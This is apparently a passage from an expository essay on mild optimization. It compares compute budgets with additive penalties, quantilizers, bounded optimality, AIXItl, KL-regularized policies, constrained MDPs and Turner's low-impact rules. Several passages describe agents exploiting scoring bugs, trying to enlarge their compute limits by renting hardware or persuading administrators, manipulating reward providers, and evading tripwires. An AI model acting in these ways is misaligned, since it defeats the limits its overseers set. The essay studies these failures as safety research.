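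The designer of a quantilizer chooses q directly, but when a designer sets a price per ticket instead, q depends on the scores, and a flaw in the scoring can make it far too small. Suppose one ticket in a million exploits a bug and scores 10,000 points, and the agent knows such tickets exist. This adds 0.01 points to the expected value of every ticket, twice the price of 0.005, so the agent keeps buying until it finds the bug, which takes a million tickets on average. Its q falls from a tenth to a millionth, and it exploits the bug every time it runs. An agent limited to ten free tickets would find the bug in about one run in 100,000.

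### Guesses that build on one another

The tenfold bound also depends on the guesses being blind and independent. Best-of-N sampling comes close to this, since the language model writes each answer without seeing the others. The system is then at most N times as likely to return any particular answer as it would be if the model wrote only one. No such bound applies to a program that uses its first attempts to improve later ones, or that works out in advance what kind of plan scores well.

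Suppose an agent understands its task well enough to identify the higher-scoring half of the remaining plans in one step and discard the rest. After ten steps, only the top 1 in 1,024 plans remain. If the top-scoring 1 in 1,000 plans are disasters, the agent picks a disaster every time, whereas ten blind guesses would pick one in about 1% of runs. Each further step doubles the amount by which the search can multiply a risk, so 20 steps could make an outcome a million times as likely.

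Here a penalty of 0.005 per halving restrains the agent more than a cap of ten does. The first halving raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.75, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The sixth adds about 0.008 and the seventh about 0.004, so the agent stops after six, with the top 1 in 64 plans remaining. It then picks a disaster in 6.4% of runs, compared with every run under the cap. This is still more than six times the risk from ten blind guesses, even though the agent takes fewer steps. A designer can therefore infer little about risk from the number of steps without also knowing how much each step narrows the search.

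An agent that reasons about its task is likely to be closer to the halving search than to the slot machine. Kinniment concedes a related limitation of her own model, which assumes that the agent knows the odds, that every plan takes the same computation to evaluate, and that the penalty measures thinking perfectly. A real agent may be unsure how much further thought would help, and deciding how long to think also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids that regress by judging whole programs instead of individual decisions to think. Kinniment expects a penalty to reduce deliberation in general, but she warns that its effect on a real agent may be less simple and less safe than satisficing. She is weakly to moderately positive about this research, but she does not expect a straightforward version to produce stable mild optimization in practice. She leaves open how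 to set the strength of the penalty, among other questions.

### Thinking about a plan and carrying it out

In the ticket model, the agent is penalized for finding plans but not for carrying them out. Kinniment doubts that a designer could separate the two, because carrying out a plan often involves further computation and an agent may keep making decisions while it acts. A practical penalty would probably apply to all the computation an agent uses, and would then affect which plan the agent chooses as well as how long it searches.

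Suppose an agent has found two ways to paint the car. The careful plan scores 0.95 and takes 60 units of computation to carry out, because it includes checking that this is the right car. The hasty plan scores 0.8 and takes 10 units. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit, the careful plan's net score is 0.89 and the hasty plan's is 0.79, so the agent checks the car. With a penalty of 0.005 per unit, the net scores are 0.65 and 0.75, so the agent skips the check. A designer who raised the penalty to make the search milder would also have made the painting less careful.

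Kinniment says a preference for simple, fast plans need not be bad. But the penalty rate controls both how mild the agent is and how strongly it prefers such plans, and the designer may need a high rate to get enough mildness. She suggests building systems in which carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount whichever plan the agent chooses. If both ways of painting the car took 10 units, the penalty would lower their scores equally and the agent would choose the careful one at either rate. Even then, she expects the penalty to favor simpler plans somewhat, because they also take less computation to think about.

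A hard budget has the same problem if it covers all computation. If the agent has 50 units for everything it computes, it cannot carry out the careful plan. A cap on the number of plans it may consider doesn't affect how it chooses between them, but someone then has to decide which of the agent's computations count as considering a plan.

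## Agents that do the best their machine allows

A designer who cannot say which computations count as considering a plan can limit all of them by fixing the machine the agent runs on. The designer must then define which program uses that machine best. Researchers have worked out several exact definitions, and under each the agent still maximizes.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian point out that no chess program on an ordinary computer can always make the move with the highest expected score. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time.

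Bounded optimality therefore ranks programs instead of moves. Let M be the machine, L the finite set of programs it can run, and E the environment, or a range of environments with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected score when M runs program l in E. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E) over all l in L

or in words, whichever program in L has the highest expected score. At least one program always qualifies, because L is finite. Its moves may be worse than a perfect player's, and it may contain no description of the score at all. It could be a fixed list of rules that never compares two actions. The maximizing happens earlier, when a designer or a learning process picks the program.

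This change does not make the behavior mild. A program that keeps pouring water still ranks above one that stops after a few buckets, so a bounded-optimal broomstick floods the workshop even if its program never compares plans.

The paper's worked example is an agent with three decision rules. Each rule takes a certain time to recommend an action, and the slower rules recommend better ones:

| Rule | Seconds needed | Expected score |
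|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.7 |

If the agent must act within six seconds, the best program runs the medium rule and scores 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that, in general, the best program for a known deadline is the single rule with the highest score among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the single rule with the highest score after the penalty. The deadline is a hard budget and the charge per second is an additive penalty. In this example, no additive penalty makes the medium rule the only best choice, because every rule earns exactly 0.1 points per second. The slow rule does best at any penalty below 0.1 points per second, and no rule is worth running at a higher penalty.

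The problem becomes harder when the agent cannot foresee the deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. An agent that runs the rules in order has the quick rule's answer after 2 seconds and the medium rule's after 7, and it never finishes the slow one. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time and after 7 seconds 30% of the time, so this program scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. The slow rule alone scores only 0.21, and no program built from these rules scores higher than 0.25.

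A simulation of a mail-sorting machine shows that the choice of program can matter. The machine reads handwritten zip codes with neural networks, which are more accurate the longer they run, and it must process each letter before the next arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. An agent's performance therefore depends on its program as well as the limit on its machine. A designer who tested the single network and judged the machine too weak to do harm would have to test again whenever someone wrote a better program.

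### The best of all short, fast programs

Finding the best program is usually much harder than defining it, and Russell and Subramanian find it only for simple machines. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes a far more general method, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. The method starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, so the limited version, AIXItl, considers only programs at most l bits long that take at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one action followed by one observation.

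The idea, which Hutter had set out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), is to run all these programs in every cycle and use the best output. The best output is hard to identify because the expected reward that AIXI would assign to it is not computable. Hutter therefore has each program output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. A program with an inflated estimate would always be chosen, so AIXItl admits only programs that come with a formal proof that their estimates are never too high.

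Before it acts, AIXItl writes out every string of a chosen length, checks which strings are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps each program of at most l bits that has such a proof. Then, in each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that has not finished by then gets an estimate of zero. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate and observes the result.

There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. If l is 100 bits, roughly a dozen typed characters, a cycle takes about 10^30 times as long as running one program. The proof search happens only once but takes even longer, because the number of strings to check doubles with each extra bit of proof length.

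AIXItl therefore exceeds the time limit t, which applies only to the programs it consults. It guarantees that no program within the limits can ever have a higher justified estimate than the one AIXItl acts on. Hutter would have preferred an agent that itself stays within t steps and matches every other program that does, but he notes that such an agent may not exist. A bounded-optimal program always exists because it needs only the best average over a given range of environments, whereas Hutter wants an agent that no rival beats after any history. AIXItl's guarantee also excludes programs that act well but cannot be proved to do so within the allowed proof length.

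The limits l and t determine how capable the consulted programs can be, but AIXItl always follows the one with the highest predicted reward. Hutter observes that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it. He regards this as a problem with any intelligence superior to humans, not with AIXI in particular. If a program within the limits finds such a plan and can prove that it yields the most reward, AIXItl carries it out.

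### Limiting how far an agent departs from its habits

A different kind of agent has a limit on how much its decisions may differ from what it would do without thinking. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that sees a predator and must choose which way to run. The antelope would be eaten before it could compare every route. It starts with some tendency to run each way, and a little thought shifts those tendencies toward the better routes.

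Let p0(x) be the default probability of action x, before any thought, and p(x) its probability afterward. The size of the shift is the relative entropy

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p0(x)]

With logarithms to base 2, D is in bits. Making certain of an action that had a default probability of one half takes one bit, and making certain of one that had a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The two designs become:

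Hard budget: maximize Σ p(x)U(x) subject to D ≤ K

Additive penalty: maximize Σ p(x)U(x) − λD

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, go directly from the budget to the penalty. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, add that the price must be the one at which the agent meets the budget. A short derivation shows that such a price exists. Write β for 1/λ, use natural logarithms, and consider the probabilities

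p*(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p0(x) exp(βU(x)) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for U(x) and substituting the result into the penalized objective gives, for any choice of p,

λ log Z − λ Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p*(x)]

The sum is the relative entropy between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p and p* are identical. The penalized agent therefore does best by choosing its actions with probabilities p*.

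By Everett's argument, p* is also the best choice for an agent whose budget equals the information that p* uses. This information rises smoothly with β, at a rate of β times the variance of the score under p*, from zero towards the amount needed to pick the top-scoring action every time. Each budget between these limits therefore matches exactly one penalty per unit of information, and a larger budget does not constrain the agent. This holds even for a list of two actions, because the agent can shift its probabilities gradually from one to the other.

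When β is zero the agent follows its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes an ordinary maximizer. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes agents between these extremes as bounded-optimal, since each gets the highest expected score possible for the information it uses.

### An ordinary action and a harmful one

Suppose an agent has only two actions. The ordinary one scores 1, and the agent takes it almost always by default. The harmful one has a default probability of one in a million, but it scores 20 because the objective is misspecified. The harmful action is then about exp(19β)/1,000,000 times as likely as the ordinary one.

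| β | Price (λ) | Probability of harmful action | Bits used | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.0006 | 1.002 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 0.73 | 1.38 | about 50% | about 9 | about 10.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 99.4% | 19.8 | 19.9 |

(The price is per natural unit of information, which is about 1.44 bits.)

The agent's random choice maximizes its score after the penalty. At β = 0.5, the mixture in the table scores 1.03, the highest any policy can reach. Always taking the ordinary action scores 1.00, and always taking the harmful one scores −7.6.

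Halving the penalty rate from 2 to 1 raises the risk of harm from slight to near certain. A designer who lowered the rate in steps of that size could see harmless behavior at one step and almost nothing but harm at the next. Raising a budget increases the risk more gradually, which gives the designer more warning. With budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 15 bits, the probability of the harmful action is about 7%, 29%, 55% and 79%. The two designs allow exactly the same set of policies, but with a budget the rise in risk is spread over nearly 20 bits.

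Even so, a relative-entropy budget of one bit lets the agent raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about one in fifteen. The budget limits only the average, so the agent can behave almost normally 93% of the time and use about 16 bits on each remaining occasion. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of its default actions also departs from the default by at most one bit, but this limit applies to every action separately, which makes it closer to a per-run cap. The quantilizer can make the harmful action at most twice as likely, or two in a million.

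There may be no good value of β. Suppose the agent can also take a useful action that scores 5 and has a default probability of 1 in 100. As β rises from zero, the useful action becomes more likely, but the probability of the harmful action grows faster and overtakes it. The probability of the useful action peaks at about 10%, and by then the probability of the harmful action is already about 20%.

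It is also uncertain how well this measure tracks computation. Gottwald and Braun treat it as a stand-in for any resource that increases with the amount of information processed, and Ortega and Braun leave its relation to running time and memory for future work. For example, an agent that thinks for a year and then does what it would have done anyway uses no bits. A designer worried about strange behavior may prefer this, since the limit restricts departures from normal behavior regardless of how much thinking led to them.

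### Where the default comes from

If the default gives an action zero probability, the formula also gives it zero probability for every β. A designer could therefore try to use a trusted person's behavior as the default. In practice, the default is usually a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that developers trained all the leading language models of the time with a penalty for departing from such a model.

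Staying close to an imitation does not guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, and the imitation takes it once in a million times. The two are almost indistinguishable. An agent that copies the imitation exactly departs from it by zero bits, but its departure from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

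Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can make the budget nearly useless. An imitator that learns from examples must remain uncertain about what the person would do in situations unlike any it has seen. It cannot rule out a simple response, and getting as much reward as possible is a simple response. It therefore gives this behavior an appreciable probability, so the agent needs few bits to switch to it. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers all computable explanations. Once something unprecedented happens, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists within a budget that depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the event and the objective.

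More training data helps very little. The next unprecedented event becomes harder to describe as the data grows, but the paper shows that this difficulty increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Developers of self-driving cars have a practical version of the problem, since they keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The researchers also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty, and the agent exploited the fact that the original model rarely ruled out simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and they consider current systems too weak to show the full failure. Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but there is no practical version to test yet.

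### The value of a larger budget

When a compute budget binds, its shadow price is positive, meaning that more computation would raise the best score the agent can reach. In the example with three rules and a six-second deadline, a machine 17% faster would finish the slow rule in time and raise the score from 0.5 to 0.7. An agent that maximizes its score would give up any amount less than 0.2 points to get that machine.

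This can lead to action only if the agent's actions can change the limit. In Russell and Subramanian's definition they cannot, because the machine M is fixed and the program's actions affect only the environment E. AIXItl likewise cuts off its programs with a timer that their actions cannot change. But a real computer is part of the environment, and people administer it. If the agent could rent a second machine or persuade an administrator to lift a quota, an accurate description of E would include those actions, and the best program for the original machine might take them. Hutter notes that a robot rewarded for its work will also maintain its own hardware, because a malfunction would lower its reward. The same reasoning applies to upgrading the hardware.

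Suppose instead that the objective gives the lowest possible score to any run in which the agent uses more than B units of computation, wherever that computation takes place. A faster machine would then let the agent finish sooner but not compute more. If hardware speed is the only limit, by contrast, nothing in the objective penalizes using a bigger machine. An additive penalty doesn't forbid any amount of computation, so the agent doesn't need permission to compute more, but it would gain if some of its computation went uncounted.

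An agent might also not represent its limit at all. Ortega and Braun propose this for a different reason: an agent that reasons about its own constraints would face a harder problem than an unconstrained one. Their decision-maker draws options at random until its resources run out, as the capped player did with tickets, and keeps the best one. It never tries to enlarge its budget, but if it happens to draw an option with a faster machine and a higher score, the agent has no reason to reject it.

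With diminishing returns, the agent's incentive to break the cap weakens as the budget grows, because each extra unit of compute is worth less to it (the shadow price falls). Tightening the cap restricts the agent's search but strengthens this incentive, so the designer needs more confidence that the agent cannot affect the cap.

### Too little stunting and too much

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses hard limits of this kind as "stunting" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A developer can stunt an AI by running it on slow hardware or hardware with little memory, or by restricting the information it receives. Bostrom sees a dilemma in how much to stunt it. If the AI is stunted too little, it may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, after which the original limit no longer protects anyone, but an AI stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software".

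This is the calibration dilemma for a hard budget, and the formal agents don't help with it. AIXItl can do whatever the best provable program of l bits and t steps can do, and nobody knows at which l and t such a program could first work out how to get a larger machine. On real hardware, that threshold also changes as programs improve, because better programs do more with the same machine, as the mail sorter did.

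An AI has many abilities, and the right amount of stunting for one may be wrong for another. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion guide to this part of the book, asks whether this makes the right level easier or harder to find. Slow hardware limits both the agent's skill at its task and its skill at escaping. Bostrom mentions preventing specific faculties from developing as another option.

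Bostrom adds that even a safely stunted AI leaves the larger problem unsolved, because somebody else may soon build one without the limit. He therefore recommends stunting only to supplement other methods during development, when it could slow an AI's gains in ability and let developers test it at several levels below full strength. He suggests pairing it with tripwires, automatic checks that shut a system down when they detect signs of danger. Some would frequently test the AI's abilities and pause it if those abilities improved unexpectedly fast, and others would monitor its use of computing resources for unexpected patterns. He doubts that tripwires could contain a full superintelligence, which might find ways around them.

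## Choosing from a list of plans: where budgets and penalties part

When thinking has diminishing returns, every compute budget has a matching price. A short list of plans may not have diminishing returns, and then a cap can lead an agent to a plan that it would not choose at any price. Suppose an agent has three options:

| Plan | Score (U) | Computation (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
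| Modest | 40 | 6 |
| Extreme | 100 | 10 |

The computation includes finding the plan and carrying it out. The designer wants the modest plan. The extreme plan does serious harm and scores higher only because the objective is misspecified.

An agent with a cap of at least 6 units but less than 10 cannot run the extreme plan, so it chooses the modest one.

With a penalty of λ per unit of computation, the modest plan has a net score of 40 − 6λ and the extreme plan has 100 − 10λ. The modest plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below about 6.67, and it beats the extreme plan only if λ is above 15. No value of λ meets both conditions. The agent runs the extreme plan if λ is below 10 and does nothing if λ is above 10.

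A designer who gradually lowers the penalty rate will therefore see an idle agent until the rate falls to 10 and a harmful one immediately afterward, however small the steps. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* warned that an agent might jump in this way, and with this list it always does. A designer who raises a cap from zero will see the agent start on the modest plan at 6 units and stay with it until the cap reaches 10, which leaves some room to notice that the job is getting done and stop raising the cap.

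### The dent in the frontier

On a graph of score against computation, the straight line from doing nothing to the extreme plan rises 10 points per unit, so it reaches 60 points at 6 units. The modest plan uses 6 units and scores 40, so it lies 20 points below the line.

An additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a plan's score for each unit of computation, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest remaining score. If the penalty rate is high, the agent does nothing, and if it is low, the agent chooses the extreme plan. No rate makes it choose the modest plan, because on a graph of score against computation, that plan lies below the straight line joining the other two. Under a hard budget, the agent chooses the highest-scoring plan that stays within the limit, so it chooses the modest plan when the budget allows that plan but not the extreme one.

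If the modest plan scored 70, it would lie above the line, and the agent would choose it at any penalty between 7.5 and about 11.67 points per unit. Returns would diminish, because the first 6 units would add about 11.67 points each and the next 4 would add 7.5 each. With a score of 40, the first 6 units add about 6.67 points each and the next 4 add 15 each, so an agent that gains from using the first 6 units after the penalty always gains more per unit from using the next 4.

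The difficulty comes from making the penalty proportional to computation, and a penalty of another form may avoid it. If the penalty is the square of the computation multiplied by a rate of 1, the modest plan nets 40 − 36 = 4 points and the other two plans net zero. This works only for rates between about 0.94 and 1.11, so the designer has to know the list well. A flat penalty is easier to set. If the agent loses 61 points for using more than 6 units and nothing otherwise, the extreme plan nets 39 and the agent chooses the modest plan, as it would under a cap. Unlike a cap, however, a flat penalty doesn't rule out a harmful plan whose score is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

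### What an average budget does

Suppose the agent does the job many times and has an average budget of 6 units per run instead of a cap on each run. Running the extreme plan in 60% of runs and doing nothing in the rest uses 6 units and scores 60 points on average, compared with 40 points for running the modest plan every time. No mixture within the budget scores higher, since no plan earns more than 10 points per unit.

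So the agent does serious harm in most of its runs. Its average computation is the same as the modest plan's, so a designer who monitored only the average would see nothing unusual.

The matching penalty is 10 points per unit, which is the shadow price of this budget, because one more unit on average would let the agent run the extreme plan in another 10% of runs, for 10 more points. At that penalty, doing nothing and running the extreme plan both net zero. Running the extreme plan in 60% of runs is therefore one of the agent's best policies, but so is running it every time, so even the correct penalty does not determine how often the agent runs it.

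### The scalarization fallacy

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, ran into the same difficulty in problems with many steps. Their standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to another state. It must also keep the expected total of some other quantity, such as energy use, within a limit.

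Replacing a limit on an expected total with a penalty can give the wrong answer, even when the penalty is the right size. This approach subtracts a penalty for each unit of the limited quantity from the reward, then solves an ordinary problem with a single reward and no limit. An ordinary problem always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but under the limit every best policy may have to be random. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call this approach the scalarization fallacy because it tries to merge several requirements into a single number, or scalar.

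The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. An agent that starts on the left can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns a point but uses one unit of a shared allowance. An agent that starts on the right earns a point and adds a unit to the allowance. Only the first step counts, and on average the agent may not use more of the allowance than it adds.

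*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works out the case where the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time. Always staying is within the limit but averages only 0.25 points. Always moving averages 1 point but uses three times as much allowance as the agent adds. The best policy within the limit is to move a third of the time, which uses exactly as much allowance as the agent adds and averages 0.5 points. With a penalty below 1 per unit of allowance used, the agent always moves, and with a penalty above 1, it always stays. At exactly 1, all policies do equally well.

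The best probability also depends on how often the agent starts in each place. If it starts on the left nine times in ten, it should move only one time in nine. Without a limit, one policy can be best from every starting point. An average limit links the starting points, because the agent can save allowance in one and use it in another.

The blog post compares the right compute penalty to an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy, so she can't work out how to play from his strategy alone. She should still mix her moves evenly, because otherwise Bob could change his strategy and win more often than he loses. Similarly, an agent facing the right penalty needs a policy that would still be best if someone could change the penalty in response.

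Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that such cases are common. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two options by coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

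Suppose the designer replaces the two requirements with a bonus for each step spent in a region, and a step at the base earns 1 point. If both bonuses are below 1, the robot returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If either is above 1, the robot goes to the region with the larger bonus and never leaves. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the best policies under the requirements are always among the best policies under the right bonuses, but picking them out can be as hard as solving the original problem.

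Their solution is to keep adjusting the bonuses while the robot works. The bonus for a region rises when the robot has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than it needs to. The robot then switches between one-sided policies that together meet the requirements over the long run, though none would on its own. Applied to the three plans, this method would keep the penalty weight close to 10, and the agent would alternate between doing nothing and running the extreme plan.

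Agents can also alternate like this while they are learning. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked steady when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. They changed the learning algorithm so that the policy converges. Ding and colleagues have two methods, one that does something similar and one that gives the agent a small reward for randomness, which makes one mixture better than all the others.

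None of these remedies would make the agent prefer the modest plan, because the agent still aims for the best average result under all of them. At every penalty rate, the modest plan's score after the penalty is at least 20 points lower than that of one of the other two plans, so even with a reward for randomness, the agent chooses it less often than that other plan.

Forbidding random choices helps with the three plans, because an agent that must do the same thing in every run can do no better than the modest plan with an average of 6 units. The blog post mentions a different reason to avoid randomness, which is that a website that randomly decides what each customer sees will face questions about accountability. But in large problems, even deciding whether any nonrandom policy meets the limits is NP-hard. The post proves this by showing that the problem is at least as hard as finding a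 round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. An agent that remembers its earlier runs could also get around the ban by scheduling the extreme plan for six of every ten runs, which a per-run cap would prevent.

### A limit that applies at every moment

Some limits depend on when an agent uses its allowance as well as how much it uses. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to reason with guidance from a larger teacher model. In one example, a small model rewarded only for correct final answers calculated a percentage as 4.76, which was wrong, and then rounded it to 5, which happened to be right.

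A common way to discourage such tricks is to penalize the small model for each token to which the teacher assigns a low probability. The penalties are summed over the whole solution, so the model can offset one very bad step with a lot of safe, predictable text. Zimmer and colleagues instead keep the average penalty so far from exceeding a threshold at any point in the solution.

They prove with two short runs that no fixed penalty per unit of computation can always replace this limit. Suppose the limit on average computation per step is 1 unit. An honest run uses 1 unit in each of its two steps and earns 1 point. A run with a trick uses 2 units in the first step and none in the second, and earns slightly more than 1 point. The honest run's average stays at 1, but the other run's average is 2 after the first step, which breaks the limit. Both runs use 2 units in total, so any fixed penalty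 lowers both scores equally, and the model chooses the trick whatever the penalty is.

A cap on the total would also fail here, though a simple cap was enough in the three-plan example. Both runs total 2, so any cap would either allow both or forbid both. For computation, the equivalent of a running limit would be a rule against using too much too early. Neither a penalty on total computation nor a cap on it can express that rule.

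The running limit gives less protection late in a solution, because a single step can cost up to the threshold multiplied by the step's position. With a threshold of 1, the hundredth step can cost 100 if the first 99 cost nothing. A limit on the average over a whole hundred-step solution would allow that cost at any step, including the first, if the other steps cost nothing. Under the running limit, the small model can offset a bad step only with safe text that comes before it.

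Zimmer and colleagues enforce the limit during training by giving any solution that breaks it a fixed reward of −20, compared with 1 for a correct answer. They report that, in every setting they tested, models trained this way reached correct answers by sound reasoning more often than models trained by the other methods. Those methods included a proportional penalty, which they tested at five rates from 0.001 to 10. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was sound.

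### Two rules for limiting impact

The most detailed comparison of budgets and penalties for a list of plans comes from work on limiting an agent's impact on the world. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), imagines an AI called Frank whose job is to fetch the pinkest object it can find. Some very pink objects are dangerous. Turner assumes that the designer already has a good measure of impact, which places dangerous objects far from Frank and reasonable ones nearby, and asks how far Frank should be allowed to go.

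Frank can follow either of two rules, both of which use a number R:

Constrained rule: choose the plan with the highest utility among those with impact of at most R

Scaled rule: choose the plan with the highest utility − impact/R

R is a budget in the constrained rule, and 1/R is the penalty weight λ in the scaled rule. Raising R makes Frank more daring under both rules, because it increases the budget in the first and lowers the penalty weight in the second.

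Turner states in Lemma 3 that if Frank would choose a plan for some R under the scaled rule, he would also choose it for some R under the constrained rule, and that the plans appear in the same order as R grows. The reverse is false, because Frank would choose the modest plan for some R under the constrained rule but for no R under the scaled rule.

Skipping a plan can be useful when the plan is harmful. Suppose a good plan scores 60 and uses 5 units, a harmful one scores 65 and uses 8, and an excellent one scores 100 and uses 10. An agent with a cap of 8 chooses the harmful plan, but no penalty per unit would make an agent choose it. Turner mainly studies the scaled rule, partly because it tends to put catastrophes further along the list. But a misspecified objective can give harmful plans exceptionally high scores, and such plans are unlikely to be skipped.

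His Theorem 4 gives the point at which an agent switches from one plan to a higher-scoring plan with more impact. In terms of price, it switches when

λ < (extra utility) / (extra impact)

Turner illustrates this with odd jobs, where money is the utility and time takes the place of impact. Mowing a lawn earns $20 and tending a garden earns $15, and each takes one hour. Delivering newspapers earns $45 and takes four hours. The price is the value you put on an hour of your time. Delivering newspapers pays $25 more than mowing for three more hours, or about $8.33 for each extra hour, so it is the best choice only if an hour of your time is worth less than that. Its average pay of $11.25 an hour is the wrong threshold, because if your time is worth that much, mowing leaves you $8.75 better off and delivering newspapers leaves you no better off. Tending the garden is never the best choice, because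 mowing pays more for the same time.

Here both rules can select every job worth considering, because the first hour of work earns $20 and each later hour earns about $8.33. Turner proves that the plans an agent chooses under the scaled rule always follow this pattern, with each step up earning less per unit than the one before. The modest plan doesn't fit the pattern, so the scaled rule never selects it.

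Turner's Corollary 7 shows that, under either rule, Frank picks the plan with the highest utility once R is large enough. When R is small enough, he picks the plan with the least impact, which normally means doing nothing. Turner summarizes the corollary by calling low-impact agents "naïve maximizers in the limit". The calibration dilemma therefore arises under both rules.

### Starting strict and relaxing slowly

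Turner proposes the familiar approach of starting strict and relaxing slowly, here by raising R from a very small value. This is safe only if useful plans appear well enough before catastrophic ones. He measures this gap with a buffer: a list of plans has an α-buffer if R can grow by a factor of at least 1 + α between those two points. With a 2-buffer, R can triple after useful plans appear, or equivalently the penalty weight can fall by two thirds, before any catastrophe becomes the agent's best choice.

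His Theorem 11 allows a designer to establish a buffer without knowing the whole list. If utility runs from 0 to 1, a sufficient condition is

(smallest impact of a catastrophe / largest impact of a reasonable plan) × (spread of utility among reasonable plans) ≥ 1 + α

In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than the worst. Multiplying 10 by 0.3 gives 3, which gives a 2-buffer.

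To see why this works, suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and catastrophes an impact of at least 10. A catastrophe can score at most 1 point more than doing nothing, so the agent won't choose one unless the penalty per unit of impact is below 0.1. The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than any inadequate plan and has an impact of at most 1, so the agent prefers it to all the inadequate plans at any penalty rate below 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent therefore does something useful and safe. A designer who starts with a high penalty rate and halves it repeatedly cannot skip that range, because its top is three times its bottom.

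A refined version of the condition also uses the score of the worst reasonable plan. If that score is 0.4, a catastrophe can improve on it by at most 0.6 and adds at least 9 units of impact. The agent won't choose a catastrophe unless the penalty per unit of impact is below 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The usable range of penalties now spans a factor of 4.5. Turner calls this 4.5-buffering, but by his own definition it is a 3.5-buffer.

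The buffer is only a ratio, so a designer can't use it to choose a starting value of R. In Turner's exercise, a team has proved that its AI has a 1-buffer and plans to start at R = 1, but that could already be too permissive. He suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. He admits that any estimate of how much more impact catastrophes have will be informal, but he thinks informal reasoning about the right quantity is better than hoping that a penalty is severe enough.

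Theorem 11 therefore gives conditions under which the sudden jump from inaction to danger cannot happen. The three plans do not meet those conditions. Dividing the scores by 100 puts them between 0 and 1, and the modest plan then scores 0.4 more than doing nothing. The extreme plan uses about 1.67 times as much computation as the modest one. The product of these two numbers is about 0.67, and it would have to be more than 1 to give any buffer.

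### Hobson's objection

In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson argued for a constraint instead of a scaling factor. He imagined an AI that finds a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which probably involves taking over the universe. He did not want the AI to carry out this plan, but under the scaled rule it would, unless the scaling factor were above 10^950.

Turner replied that utility in his setup is bounded between 0 and 1, so no plan can gain more than 1 point, and a plan with an impact of 10^50 is worth carrying out only if the penalty per unit of impact is below 10^−50. He added that the scaled rule is fine if the conditions of Theorem 11 hold, and that there are good theoretical reasons to avoid constraints, though he did not give them in the comment. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* also bounds the agent's utility so that a huge gain cannot outweigh a huge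 impact, and recommends a bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty.

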